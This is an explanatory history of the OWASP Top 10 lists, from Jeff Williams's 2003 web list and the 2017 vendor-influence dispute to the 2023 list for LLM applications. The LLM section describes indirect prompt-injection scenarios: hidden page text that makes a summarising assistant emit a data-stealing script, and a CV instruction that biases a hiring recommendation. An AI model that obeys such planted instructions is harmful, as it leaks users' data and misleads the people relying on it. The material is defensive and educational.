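# Jeff Williams on the OWASP Top 10 and the list for large language model applications

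## 2002 to 2003: why Williams wanted a list of ten

The OWASP Top 10 is a list of the most critical security risks in web applications. It is published and revised every few years by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP; the W stood for Web until 2023), a non-profit that offers free guidance on software security. Jeff Williams wrote the first version, released in January 2003. Twenty years later, his colleague Steve Wilson drafted a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text, code or commands from their input.

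Both lists concern application security, the protection of software against attacks on its own code and logic rather than on the network around it. A firewall controls which traffic may enter a company's network, but it has to let in HTTP requests to a public website, since browsers use these messages to ask for pages and submit forms. An attack typed into a form arrives inside a valid request, and often only the application's own code can stop it. OWASP (2003) made this argument in the press release for the first list and concluded that application code is part of an organisation's security perimeter, whether or not anyone treats it that way.

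In *User:Jeff Williams*, an autobiographical page on OWASP's old wiki, Williams recalls that he set out to design user interfaces and got into security by accident in 1992, on a Navy system. In 1998 he was working for the hosting company Exodus Communications when a very large customer insisted that every line of code be reviewed before its applications went online, and he built a team to do it. In April 2002 he and several colleagues founded Aspect Security, a consultancy that worked only on application security. He took over as leader of OWASP in 2003 and chaired it until 2012. He later co-founded Contrast Security, which sells runtime protection, software that runs inside an application to observe its behaviour and detect or block attacks. OWASP still listed him as Contrast's founder and chief technology officer in the programme of a 2026 conference.

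### The list that agencies already had

When Aspect opened, American government agencies were already working from a list by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. SANS had published ten serious vulnerabilities in July 2000 and expanded the list to twenty in October 2001. ESJ's *SANS Identifies Top 20 Vulnerabilities in Windows and Unix* (2002) covered the next update, which SANS issued with the FBI. Most of the entries in eWeek's *Top 20 Vulnerabilities* (2002) are names of products and network services, such as Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web server, the Apache web server and the mail program Sendmail. Thousands of organisations ran the same product and so had the same flaw, which a scanner could look for and a patch or a changed setting could usually fix.

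That made the list easy to organise work around. Carlson (2002), in *Feds, SANS Unveil Top 20 Vulnerabilities*, reported that the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, was setting up a task force to draft specifications for hiring vendors to find and remove the twenty vulnerabilities. Several security companies released scanning products for the list on the day it came out. The agency's model was NASA, whose centres had agreed on their most exploited weaknesses and scanned 80,000 systems for them. According to Alan Paller, the research director of SANS, about one attack in ten had got through at NASA in early 2000, and by late 2002 it was about one in 200. Paller was promoting the list, however, and his figures concern NASA's own selection of weaknesses. The planned contracts and the scanning products are better evidence that a short list can influence spending.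 Paller wanted to go further, and SANS (2002) announced a plan to have businesses demand proof from their partners that they had eliminated at least the twenty.

All this left out the code that organisations wrote for themselves. Williams remembers meetings in which agency officials agreed that their applications were a problem, but said they were managing security according to the SANS Top 20. He went home and, "literally in the shower", wished for an application security top ten. He tells much the same story in InfoSec Institute's *Transform your organization with a Security Champion*, an interview from the late 2010s, where he says people promised to look at applications "maybe after I finished the 20" and he knew that they never would. Williams was recalling this years later, and the shower detail sounds like part of a story he has told often, but he did make the same complaint in writing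 before the list existed.

### Frequency or risk

Williams made his case for a list of ten on a public mailing list for web security specialists. On 30 November 2002 Mark Curphey, who had announced OWASP's launch a year earlier, opened a thread there. In *Top Ten Web App Sec Problems*, Curphey (2002) said he planned to track vulnerabilities on OWASP's new website and build a "top ten in the wild" from them, and asked whether anyone had good statistics. In a second message, Curphey (2002) gave as an example a paper by Andrew Jaquith, which reported serious flaws in session management, the way an application keeps track of who has logged in, in 79% of the applications reviewed. For parameter manipulation, where a user alters the values that a page sends back, the figure was 73%. The natural list to build from such numbers is a ranking by frequency.

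Steven Christey edited CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws that the research organisation MITRE maintains. Christey (2002) found that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted site to pass malicious code to a visitor's browser, was the second most reported flaw of the year in software of any kind. SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a site, was "not that frequent". Christey called several of his percentages wild guesses.

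Williams replied that evening with eighteen candidates, but he doubted the whole approach. Williams (2002) pointed out that many serious flaws exist only in one site's custom code and so never reach a public catalogue. He trusted the databases less than the judgement of people who had spent the past few years working with web applications. He also proposed questions that could not be answered by counting, such as how easy a flaw is to discover, whether tools for finding it already exist, and what happens once somebody exploits it.

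Christey then asked what the criterion was, if not frequency, and what the list was supposed to achieve. Williams answered on 4 December 2002 in a single paragraph, which contains most of the reasoning behind the Top 10.

Williams (2002) first argued that flaws were measured so poorly that the counts did not represent reality. Public databases left out flaws in individual websites, and companies kept quiet about flaws in their own sites, "assuming that they even uncover them". A frequency table built on such data mostly reflects what researchers look for. Christey (2002) agreed the same day, although this cast doubt on his own statistics. He wrote that public reports followed fads and that cross-site scripting was popular because it was so easy to find.

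Williams proposed using aggregate risk to government and industry instead of frequency. Risk here combines how likely a weakness is to be exploited with how much harm would follow, and "aggregate" means adding this up across every organisation that has the flaw. As an invented example, suppose flaw A is in 60 of 100 websites, and each affected site has a 5% chance per year of an attack that costs $10,000. The expected loss is 60 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $30,000 a year. Flaw B is in only 10 of the sites, but each has a 20% chance per year of an attack that costs $500,000, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.20 × $500,000, or $1,000,000 a year. Flaw A ranks first by frequency, but flaw B ranks first by risk because its expected loss is more than thirty times as large.

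Williams had just complained that nobody could measure how common the flaws were, but his alternative also needed likelihood and loss, which were even harder to measure. He argued that the list did not have to be perfect. A best guess at the big problems of the coming year would do, and OWASP could update it periodically, as SANS did. The example suggests that a guess is good enough when the gap between flaws is large, since the estimate for flaw B could be thirty times too high and B would still come out ahead. A guess is much less help when two flaws are close. Christey's comment on aggregate risk was "easier said than done", and OWASP later more or less conceded the point. In the background notes to the second edition, OWASP (2004) admitted that no reliable statistics existed and that there was no "right" answer. It put the ten in no particular order, because ranking them by aggregate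 risk was almost impossible.

Williams ended his answer with the effect of such lists on spending. He was "not a huge fan" of the SANS list, but he credited it with a tremendous effect on security spending and with creating a whole market for scanning. Spending on web application security was a tiny fraction of spending on network security, and he doubted that the risks were anywhere near so unequal. He attributed the gap to applications being easy to ignore, whereas a top ten "is easy to focus on and manage to". His explanation is more about managers than software, and the contracts and scanners that Carlson had described two months earlier support it. Williams also stood to gain, since Aspect sold the kind of service that such spending would buy.

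Readers still took the list for a ranking by frequency. The day after its release, Leyden (2003) summarised it for *The Register* in *Want to know the ten most critical web app vulnerabilities?* and called buffer overflows, the fifth entry, arguably the most common risk of all. An editor inserted a question asking why, in that case, they weren't number one. In the release notes for the 2010 edition, OWASP (2010) said that it now ranked by estimated risk "instead of relying solely on the frequency" of each weakness, so the project itself had for a time used the method that Williams argued against in 2002.

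The choice of data still affects the ranking. *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken, compares OWASP's 2025 edition with the same year's CWE Top 25, which covers weaknesses in all kinds of software and, according to the paper, follows the number of CVE reports. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection take the first two places in the CWE list, while OWASP includes both under injection, which it ranks fifth. The lists differ partly because OWASP considers how many applications have a flaw, and the flaw's impact, rather than how many reports mention it. They also differ because some flaws never appear in CVE, which was Williams's complaint in 2002.

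### The release of January 2003

Putting the list together took little time. Williams told InfoSec Institute that he wrote down his own ten, brought them to work, argued with his colleagues for a few days and then wrote up the result. The evidence was their impression of what mattered after three or four years of reviewing applications for large companies. Late on 12 January 2003 Williams (2003), in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, sent the mailing list an advance copy of the press release, and OWASP published the report the next day. Route Fifty's *Open-source group names 10 scariest Web vulnerabilities* (2003) gave the ten as:

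1. Unvalidated parameters
2. Broken access control
3. Broken account and session management
4. Cross-site scripting flaws
5. Buffer overflows
6. Command injection flaws
7. Error-handling problems
8. Insecure use of cryptography
9. Remote administration flaws
10. Web and application server misconfiguration

Broken access control means that an application fails to enforce limits on what a logged-in user may see or do. In ESJ's *Top Ten Web Application Weak Spots* (2003), which also names Aspect as the report's sponsor, Williams described access control as keeping one user's information away from other users, and warned against identifiers that an attacker can manipulate. For example, if a shop stores a customer's account number in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request, a customer who changes the number from 1041 to 1042 may see another customer's orders.

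Command injection happens when an application passes a user's input to another program that executes commands, such as a database. In a simple example from OWASP's 2010 edition, a page builds its database query by pasting the account number from the web address between quotation marks. The attacker supplies text that closes the quotation and adds a condition that is always true, that 1 equals 1. The database then returns every customer's record instead of one.

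Neither of these is a flaw in a product, so no vendor can issue a patch for either. OWASP chose the SANS format deliberately, as OWASP (2004) explained in the introduction to the second edition, but it had to list categories instead of products because every website is different. Williams had borrowed the format that made the SANS list attractive to managers, but his list was harder to check against. An agency could scan for most of the SANS entries and tick them off, while checking for "broken access control" takes somebody who knows what each user of that particular application should be allowed to do.

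According to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of Wilson's O'Reilly book, Williams wrote the first list in 2001. Messages on the mailing list rule this out, because Curphey was still asking for statistics to build a top ten from at the end of November 2002, and Williams was still narrowing down his candidates in December. The mistake probably comes from the founding of OWASP itself, which Curphey (2001) announced in *Announcement : The Open Web Application Security Project*. The announcement described two initial projects, a common vocabulary for attacks and a framework for testing, but no top ten.

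Two of the outside experts quoted in OWASP's press release praised the list for different reasons. Christey expected it to let buyers hold vendors to "a minimum set of expectations" and identify those who fell short. He had told Williams in December that he wanted something like this, and had called the idea "a little pie-in-the-sky". Peter Neumann, who moderated a long-running forum on computer risks, said the list addressed "the tip of an enormous iceberg", since most software was written with no regard for security principles or even common sense. If Neumann was right, a vendor could meet Christey's minimum and still sell insecure software.

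OWASP now addresses this problem by calling the Top 10 an awareness document, meant to make people notice a problem and start work on it, not to specify or verify what they must do. For verification, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, a set of testable requirements, and it describes the Top 10 as the "bare minimum" for anyone who insists on using it as a standard. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) presents this as a change from a list of flaws that "require immediate remediation" to a means of raising awareness.

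The list was meant to raise awareness from the beginning, though. In CRN's *Group Names Top Web Application Flaws*, Williams called it a "call to arms", and Curphey (2003), in *OWASP Survey 2003*, wrote that its purpose was to create awareness among executives. But the early texts don't draw a firm line between awareness and obligation. Williams also told CRN that organisations should demand applications without these flaws. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004), the second edition, used the phrase "awareness document" on its front page, but its introduction praised companies for adopting the list as a "minimum standard".

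Williams had hoped the list would do more than raise awareness. He told InfoSec Institute that he had planned to publish the ten, help people get them under control, and then move on to harder problems.

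## 2004 to 2017: wide use, little improvement and a dispute over vendor influence

Ten years after the first list, Williams wrote that this plan had failed. In Contrast Security's *The OWASP Top Ten and Beyond* (2013), which also ran in InformationWeek, he recalled that the goal had been to "raise the floor every few years" and called the results essentially trivial. He wrote that nobody had eliminated even one category of application security problem in those ten years. His example was SQL injection, which dated from 1998 and which he blamed for 83% of breaches over the previous fifteen years. He gave no source for that figure, which is very high for a single type of flaw.

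Unlike the first list, the 2013 edition drew on data about more than 500,000 vulnerabilities in thousands of applications at hundreds of organisations. Williams credited the data to eight security firms, while OWASP counted eight datasets from seven firms (four consultancies and three tool vendors). The data covered only how common each weakness was. The authors still estimated how easy each weakness was to find and exploit, and how much harm it did.

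A count of half a million vulnerabilities could show that the old categories were still around, but not whether applications had become safer since 2003, because nobody had made a comparable count then. Changes in rank between editions were also hard to interpret. Broken authentication rose from third place to second in 2013, but OWASP thought this was probably because testers were looking harder for it.

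Williams's verdict shows only that awareness alone was not enough to eliminate any category in ten years. It doesn't show what would have happened without the list. Elimination is also a strict test, since a flaw that fell from 60 in every 100 websites to 5 would still count as a failure.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) fell even further, at least according to OWASP's figures. In this attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In OWASP's example, the page has an invisible image whose address is an instruction to the bank to transfer money to the attacker. When the browser tries to load the image, it automatically attaches the cookie that identifies the customer, so the bank can't tell the request from a real one. The usual defence is to put an unpredictable value in every genuine form and reject requests that lack it.

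OWASP added CSRF to the list in 2007. It dropped from fifth place to eighth in 2013, which Williams and his co-authors attributed to its six years on the list. By 2017 testers found it in only 5% of applications, and OWASP removed it. In OWASP's announcement of the final edition (OWASP, 2017), Andrew van der Stock, who led the project by then, called this "a huge success" and estimated that about 100% of applications had been vulnerable in 2007. But he also wrote that there had been no data on CSRF in 2007, so the 100% figure is a guess.

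Van der Stock added that anyone who used a modern framework, the ready-made code on which developers build applications, was "pretty much covered without doing anything". Framework developers may have added the protection because of the list or because of the attacks themselves, and OWASP's figures can't show which. Either way, much of the improvement came from safer defaults rather than from each developer learning about the problem.

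In 2013, Williams explained the limited improvement by saying that the Top 10 was "only an awareness document" and one tiny first step, although he knew of no better one. He advised readers to pick a single item, put sensors for it into development and testing, and display the results for all their applications on a live dashboard. For SQL injection, a sensor could detect whether text from a user ever reaches the database as part of a command, and the dashboard would show how many applications still allowed it. Once that item was covered, the company would add others. This applied the original plan to a single company, with the measurements that the industry as a whole never had. Contrast sells such sensors, so the advice also suited his business.

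### An awareness document used as a standard

Many organisations used the list as a standard rather than a first step. In the final 2017 edition, OWASP wrote that the original goal had been simply to raise awareness, but that the list had become "the de facto application security standard". Part of the reason was that security companies built it into their products. TechBeacon (2017) reported that vendors, from bug bounty portals to makers of vulnerability scanners, sorted their findings by Top 10 category. A customer who receives such a report can easily start to demand that there be no findings in any of the ten categories.

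OWASP's later advice explains why such a demand makes little sense for some entries, such as logging and monitoring. According to OWASP, a tool can notice when code contains no logging, but may be unable to tell whether an application logs critical security breaches. A penetration tester, who attacks a system with the owner's permission, often works on a test copy that nobody watches as closely as the real system, and so learns little about whether anyone would notice a real attack. An assessor has to interview staff and look at how they handled past incidents to find out. Insecure design, an entry from 2021, is beyond most forms of testing. OWASP therefore discouraged tool vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue".

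Williams had made a similar complaint much earlier, in an interview on his wiki page that apparently dates from about 2007. He said OWASP was starting to go after companies that claimed their products "address the OWASP Top Ten" or enable "OWASP Compliance". He regarded such claims as abuse of OWASP's name, and he had written the rules for its conferences and local chapters to keep vendors from using either for marketing.

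Neither OWASP nor Williams was entirely consistent about this. In 2004 OWASP praised companies for adopting the list as a minimum standard, and in 2017 it worded the entries "in a testable way" to make adoption easier. Williams wrote in Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10* (2017) that Contrast could address most of the items "out-of-box, or by creating custom rules". He did not claim to cover all of them, but the wording is close to what he had objected to.

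### McGraw's case against top-ten lists

Gary McGraw, who wrote the textbook *Software Security*, doubted that generic lists helped much even as an introduction. He set out his objections in InformIT's *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don't Work* (2009), shortly after that year's CWE Top 25 came out.

One objection was that the lists favoured coding bugs over design flaws. McGraw put the split between the two at roughly half and half, so a company that worked through a list of bugs could leave half of its problems untouched. Pasting a user's text into a database query is a bug that a programmer can fix by changing a few lines. But if a bank resets the password of anyone who gives the right date of birth, the code may do exactly what its designers wanted, and correcting individual lines won't help.

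McGraw also thought the lists helped auditors more than developers. An auditor looks for mistakes, and a list of common ones speeds this up. A developer has to produce something that works and can get it wrong in countless ways, so McGraw thought it more efficient to teach the right way. For example, a developer who always sends the user's text to the database separately from the command doesn't need to recognise every form of SQL injection.

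Williams could accept most of this, since he had never claimed that the list would teach anyone to write secure code. His wiki page lists a guide to preventing cross-site scripting and a library of ready-made security functions among his other projects, and both give the kind of positive help McGraw wanted. McGraw's objection about design also applies less to the OWASP list than to a list of programming errors, because broken access control, which is often a design problem, had been on the OWASP list since 2003. OWASP answered the objection more directly in 2021 by adding insecure design, but most tests can't check for it.

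The two men did disagree about executives. McGraw first objected that executives don't care about technical bugs and should ask which applications matter most to the business. Williams had started from the opposite experience, with officials who organised their work around a list of technical bugs. In April 2017 he told SD Times (2017) that the Top 10 was incredibly useful to organisations with extremely low awareness because it could help an internal "champion" win executive support for a security programme. Both can be right, since a list may persuade an executive to start a programme and still be a poor guide to where the programme should spend its money. McGraw granted that the lists got people thinking about attackers and that almost any attention to the problem was good.

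McGraw also warned that using a generic list to drive a security programme would be "a major mistake", because each organisation's worst problems are different. Williams's advice to pick one of the ten and measure it comes close to that mistake. However, McGraw thought a list of an organisation's own top defects was very powerful, and Williams told readers not to measure themselves against what others were doing. The two nearly agree if a company uses its own test results to pick its one item.

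### Listing a problem before the data demand it

Williams described a second use for the list in a 2017 statement to the magazine CSO, as reproduced in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* (2017). He said the project selected issues from data but had also always asked experts what it could include to help the industry "get in front of problems instead of being reactive". His examples were CSRF in 2007 and libraries with known vulnerabilities in 2013.

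This makes sense because security firms count what they test for, and they seldom test for a problem that few people have heard of, so a list based only on their data will be late. OWASP (2017) states in its summary of the June 2017 OWASP summit that the 2007 edition used only CVE data and that the authors added CSRF by judgement. Van der Stock says that he included it. The example supports Williams's account of how the project worked, but Williams was not necessarily the one who foresaw the problem.

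The other example involves code that developers don't write themselves. An application may use hundreds of outside libraries, which run with all of its privileges, so a hole in one library becomes a hole in every application that contains the affected version. Before giving this problem its own entry in 2013, OWASP mentioned it only within another entry. In this case there were some data, because Aspect had studied 113 million library downloads and found that 26% had known vulnerabilities. By 2017 OWASP reported that a range of free and commercial tools had become available to address the problem, which was still prevalent but less widespread. Williams and his co-author believed that the entry had contributed to both changes. They were judging their own work, though the tools did follow the entry, much like the scanning market that Williams credited to the SANS list in 2002.

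A Top 10 entry can create a market, and the companies that sell in that market profit from it. In 2013 Aspect led the project and had also done the study behind the new entry. Williams recalled that people accused Aspect of benefiting from the additions. He agreed that it did, and said everyone else also benefited when people knew more about application security.

### The dispute over A7

In April 2017 Williams and Dave Wichers, who had co-founded Aspect with him and now led the Top 10 project, released a draft of the next edition. Its new seventh entry, A7, was called "Insufficient Attack Protection". According to the draft, most applications just reject an invalid input and let the attacker keep trying. The draft called for applications to detect input that no legitimate user could send, and to respond by alerting staff or blocking the source. It also called for owners to patch quickly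 and, if they couldn't fix a critical hole within a day, to use a "virtual patch", which blocks attempts to exploit the hole while the faulty code stays in place. It listed web application firewalls, which filter traffic on its way to an application, runtime protection, and AppSensor, a free OWASP project, as ways to do this.

In his blog post on the draft, Williams called A7 a "new requirement", dismissed web application firewalls as ineffective and presented Contrast's runtime protection as a product that worked. In *OWASP Top 10 2017 draft released*, juerkkil (2017) alleged that Contrast had lobbied for the entry. Because companies around the world benchmarked themselves against the list, he saw the entry as a great business opportunity for Contrast and thought the questions about OWASP's independence were justified. Johansson (2018) listed the criticisms under the heading "valid and invalid"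 in *OWASP Top 10 2017*, a set of slides with material from van der Stock. One criticism was that A7 and another new entry, on the interfaces programs use to exchange data, amounted to "failure to buy a tool" and came from a vendor that both sold such tools and set the standard.

Waratek (2017) also sold runtime protection, but it asked OWASP to remove the A7 entry. It argued that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility, and that no vendor should lead the project if it seemed to benefit. Waratek may have enjoyed embarrassing a rival, but A7 would probably have brought it customers.

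Some objections had nothing to do with Contrast. A7 described a missing defence, while the other entries mostly described weaknesses an attacker could exploit. juerkkil gave the example of a website that only serves fixed pages, where a firewall would only add more software that could fail. Scott Arciszewski made a broader argument in Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Checklist-Driven Security Considered Harmful*. He thought checklists were "the wrong tool for the job", since any short list omits problems that matter a great deal in some projects, such as weak random numbers. He didn't think OWASP's team was corrupt or incompetent.

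A7 had independent defenders too. In *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts*, raesene (2017) pointed out that almost every application already has some attack protection, because it locks an account after too many wrong passwords. It could also lock the account when somebody submits a value that isn't in a drop-down menu, which ordinary users almost never do. He answered the complaint about missing data by asking how anyone would collect them, since no scanner reports that an application failed to block it. Miessler (2017), who led several other OWASP projects, loved the category but disliked its name and wanted the "blatant promotion of specific companies and products" removed from the draft.

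Williams replied that the process was open to anyone and that the draft was only a proposal. He wrote that more than twenty vendors sold runtime protection, that free alternatives existed, and that Aspect and Contrast gained far more from entries such as SQL injection than from A7. That may be true, but sellers of every kind of scanner also gained from the SQL injection entry, while A7 benefited a smaller group that included Contrast.

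His better argument was that the industry had concentrated on clean code and "all the focus on hygiene hasn't worked", so publishing the same ten again would change nothing. This follows from what he had written in 2013, and the new data gave it some support, with an average of 20.5 serious vulnerabilities per application. He also said he had been teaching the idea of runtime protection for at least fifteen years. His wiki page supports this claim, describing a program he wrote soon after the release of Java 1.0 in the 1990s, which altered other programs as they loaded so that a monitor could check their sensitive operations. Contrast works on a similar principle. Williams probably believed in runtime protection long before he sold it, but he still had a conflict of interest.

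OWASP found no misconduct. In a May post for OWASP (2017), Matt Tesauro, the senior employee in charge of its projects, wrote that he had seen no violation of the rules. He said this release was the most open so far, with the underlying data available to everyone, and added that vendors saw winners and losers in every edition.

Wichers and Williams nevertheless handed the project to van der Stock in late May. Neil Smithline, Torsten Gigler and Brian Glas joined him in the leadership. In June the summit decided to ask OWASP's board to require its most important projects to have at least two leaders from different firms, to avoid vendor lock-in, "either real or perceived". In August OWASP (2017) announced that data would determine eight of the ten entries and a survey of professionals the other two. It also said that developers should be able to deal with every entry without paid tools.

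The final edition came out in November without "Insufficient Attack Protection". More than 500 people had answered the survey, and one of the two entries they chose was "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring". This entry kept the idea that organisations should notice and respond to attacks, but dropped the draft's emphasis on applications that block attacks themselves. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people saw this, too, as a missing control and not a weakness. He defended it by saying that the community had selected it and that organisations still took more than half a year to detect a breach. OWASP could still list a problem before the data supported doing so, but the project's leaders no longer made that choice alone.

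## 2023: Williams and the first list for LLM applications

In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, then Contrast's chief product officer, drafted a top ten for LLM applications, which were so new that hardly any data existed on their flaws. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in late 2022, and companies were already connecting such models to their own software. Wilson had spent his career on large business systems, and Contrast was his first job in security.

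Steve Wilson has told the story of the draft twice. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, recorded in June 2023, he said that he had researched the security of LLMs and written a top ten "just for fun". He was a little embarrassed when he sent it to Williams. He said Williams replied that it was better than what anybody starts with and that Wilson should propose it to OWASP as a project.

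In his O'Reilly book, Wilson added that ChatGPT had done most of the writing. He had found plenty of research on AI security in general but little organised work on LLMs, so he collected papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. He then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked for a top ten for LLMs in a similar format. He didn't tell Williams that ChatGPT had written most of the result. He wanted to know whether it looked novel and worth pursuing.

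Both accounts are Wilson's, and Williams seems to have published nothing substantial about the LLM list. Wilson recorded the podcast within weeks or months of the exchange, so he probably had the gist right. Williams's praise was modest. He compared the draft with other people's first attempts and thought it deserved a project, but that doesn't amount to endorsing the ten entries. His reply also doesn't show what he thought of machine-written lists, because he didn't know he was reading one.

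Many of the entries in the first public draft, which ReversingLabs printed in June 2023, did not last. Prompt injection was at the top, but several other entries closely resembled ones on the web list, including insufficient access controls and improper error handling, both of which Williams had listed in 2003. This may be because ChatGPT stayed close to the examples Wilson gave it. By version 0.5, five weeks after the project's announcement, the working group had kept only half of what OWASP (2023) called the "straw man" list. It dropped "inadequate AI alignment", which covered models whose objectives don't match their intended use. Most of the additions concerned what developers build around a model, such as the plugins that connect it to other services.

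### Two months and several hundred volunteers

OWASP (2023) announced the project on 23 May, after its board approved it. In the announcement, Wilson wrote that much had been written about the new threats, but programmers had no single, vetted place to learn about them. He told ReversingLabs that he had expected ten or fifteen people to be interested. About 170 joined the opening video call on 31 May, and 260 had signed up for the working group by early June.

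Wilson gave the group eight weeks to produce a finished list. He told The Application Security Podcast that companies were rushing LLM features to market without basic knowledge of how to do it safely, and that if the list took until the following year, the field would have changed completely by the time it came out. Williams made a similar argument in 2002 for publishing a best guess and updating it later. Wilson planned to revise the list every six to twelve months and to add data from real breaches as it became available.

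The group published version 1.0 on 1 August, nine weeks after the opening call, and version 1.1 on 16 October. In version 1.1, OWASP (2023) counted nearly 500 experts, including more than 125 active contributors. Members spent a month proposing vulnerabilities, wrote up 43, and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams worked on each entry and put it out for public review. A core group of 15 ran the project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

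Members explained the ranking more by likelihood than by harm. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugins ranked lower because an application without plugins doesn't have the problem. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, Wilson said prompt injection won the votes because it was the most exploitable weakness at the time.

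It is hard to attribute harm to a single entry on the list, though. Wilson added that many attacks start with prompt injection but need two or three other weaknesses before anything bad happens. The same injected text may make a chatbot that can only reply give a rude answer, and make one with inbox access delete a user's emails. Williams's method of multiplying likelihood by loss would give very different results for these two applications, even though they share the flaw.

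### What the list told developers

Version 1.1 kept the ten entries of version 1.0. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), it dealt with 35 suggested improvements, clarified the differences between related risks and added a diagram of where they arise in a typical application. The ten were:

1. Prompt injection: text that makes the model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user
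2. Insecure output handling: the application passes the model's output to other software without checking it
3. Training data poisoning: somebody tampers with the data from which the model learns
4. Model denial of service: an attacker's requests use so much computing power that the service slows down or becomes very expensive to run
5. Supply chain vulnerabilities: flaws in models, datasets or plugins that come from other organisations
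6. Sensitive information disclosure: the model reveals confidential data in its answers
7. Insecure plugin design: plugins accept unsafe input or fail to check permissions
8. Excessive agency: the model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs
9. Overreliance: people or systems trust the model's output without adequate oversight
10. Model theft: an outsider copies a company's proprietary model

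An assistant that summarises web pages can have both of the top two vulnerabilities on the list. Suppose a user has been discussing a confidential contract with the assistant and then asks it to summarise a page. The application sends the model the conversation, the request and the text of the page. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the page, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the model to ignore the request and include a short script in its answer. Because the model receives all of this as text, it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's and may follow the attacker's. OWASP calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never communicates with the model directly.

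The script in the model's answer is only text until the application inserts the answer into its own web page unchecked. The user's browser then runs the script as part of the site, and the script can read the conversation on the page and send it to the attacker. This is insecure output handling. It is also cross-site scripting, which was fourth on Williams's list in 2003, except that the malicious code now arrives through a model.

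OWASP told developers that no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection exists within the LLM and that they should limit the damage. It advised them to give the model only the access it needs and to have the user approve sensitive actions, such as sending or deleting emails. It also advised them to keep text from outside sources separate from the user's request and label it as untrusted. In the example, a label might make the model less likely to obey the hidden instruction, but the developer can't count on it.

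The advice on output handling is firmer. Developers should treat the model like any other user, check its responses before passing them to other functions, and encode whatever they send to a browser. Encoding replaces the characters that mark the start and end of a script with codes that the browser displays as ordinary symbols. The user would then see a strange line of text in the summary, but the script wouldn't run. OWASP referred developers to its Application Security Verification Standard for the details, so on this point the awareness document led directly to testable requirements.

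Encoding doesn't help when the attacker only wants the model to write particular text. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model recommends the applicant regardless of the rest of the CV. The attack involves no code, and the output looks like any other recommendation.

Besides leaking a conversation, unchecked output can let an attacker who influences it run commands on the computer that hosts the application. Gavin Klondike, who worked on both entries, described such a flaw in LangChain on The Application Security Podcast. LangChain, a library that developers use to connect models to other software, passed a model's output straight to a program that executes Python code. Klondike thought developers were forgetting twenty or thirty years of security lessons by treating a model as just another trusted function.

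Wilson also distinguished old problems from new ones in What's the BUZZ?'s *Secure Your LLM Against Common Vulnerabilities*. He called SQL injection well solved, since everybody knows how to prevent it and it returns only because people forget. With an LLM, developers have no equally dependable way to separate commands from a user's text. Wilson compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which an attacker talks an employee into breaking the rules. In Contrast Security's *A CISO's response to OWASP's Top 10 Generative AI vulnerabilities*, the company's security chief, David Lindner, guessed that nobody could yet solve half of the ten problems in the first draft.

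### Expert judgement in 2003 and 2023

Both lists relied on expert judgement because little data was available. The public catalogues that Williams distrusted in 2002 were still of limited use in 2023. Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that CVE would have to change to cover attacks written in ordinary language. Williams and a few colleagues at one consultancy decided on the first web list in several days, while hundreds of volunteers from AI companies, security firms, cloud providers and universities spent about two months on the LLM list.

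The larger group was less likely to reflect one company's clients or interests. It could correct mistakes a small team might miss, and it replaced half of Wilson's draft. But voting doesn't remove an error that most voters share. The volunteers could read the same papers and news stories, and prompt injection was already the best-known attack on LLMs. Christey had warned in 2002 that reports of web flaws followed fads, and expert votes may do the same.

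Williams's team also had years of experience with web applications, whereas few people in 2023 had worked on LLM application security for more than a few months. Chris Romeo, one of the podcast's hosts, told ReversingLabs that security people had no substantial training in AI and that everyone was "trying to figure this out at the same time". OWASP still ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 edition, which Coker (2026) described in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

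The intended readers were different too. Williams had managers and their budgets in mind in 2002, while Wilson wrote mainly for developers adding LLMs to their products. Each entry in the LLM list included attack scenarios and advice on prevention. Wilson's book describes the original web list as a resource for developers too, which leaves out the managers.

As in 2003, OWASP was unclear about how much weight its new list should carry. OWASP calls it a "standard awareness document" in the project's public repository, but Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that he wanted standards bodies and regulators to build on it. The US Department of Health and Human Services had already cited an unfinished version, 0.5, in a July advisory on AI and cybersecurity.

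### Contrast's prompt-injection test

On 3 August, two days after the list's release, Contrast Security (2023) announced that its testing product could now look for prompt injection. Wilson said in the announcement that Contrast was the first to respond to "this new industry standard list" with such a capability. The company did not quote Williams.

Wilson was therefore leading the list while helping to sell a product for its first entry, prompt injection. A similar overlap had caused the dispute over A7 in 2017, but the case for this entry was stronger. Hundreds of people from many organisations had taken part, and prompt injection had come first in every public draft, so Contrast needed no inside knowledge to prepare a test in advance. Wilson had left Contrast by the autumn, and OWASP (2026) now lists his employer as Exabeam, another security company.

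Wilson spoke openly about the commercial value of a list on The Application Security Podcast. He said vendors promise that every application security tool, including Contrast's, will help customers with the OWASP Top 10, but until August 2023 tool makers had no similar list to target for AI.

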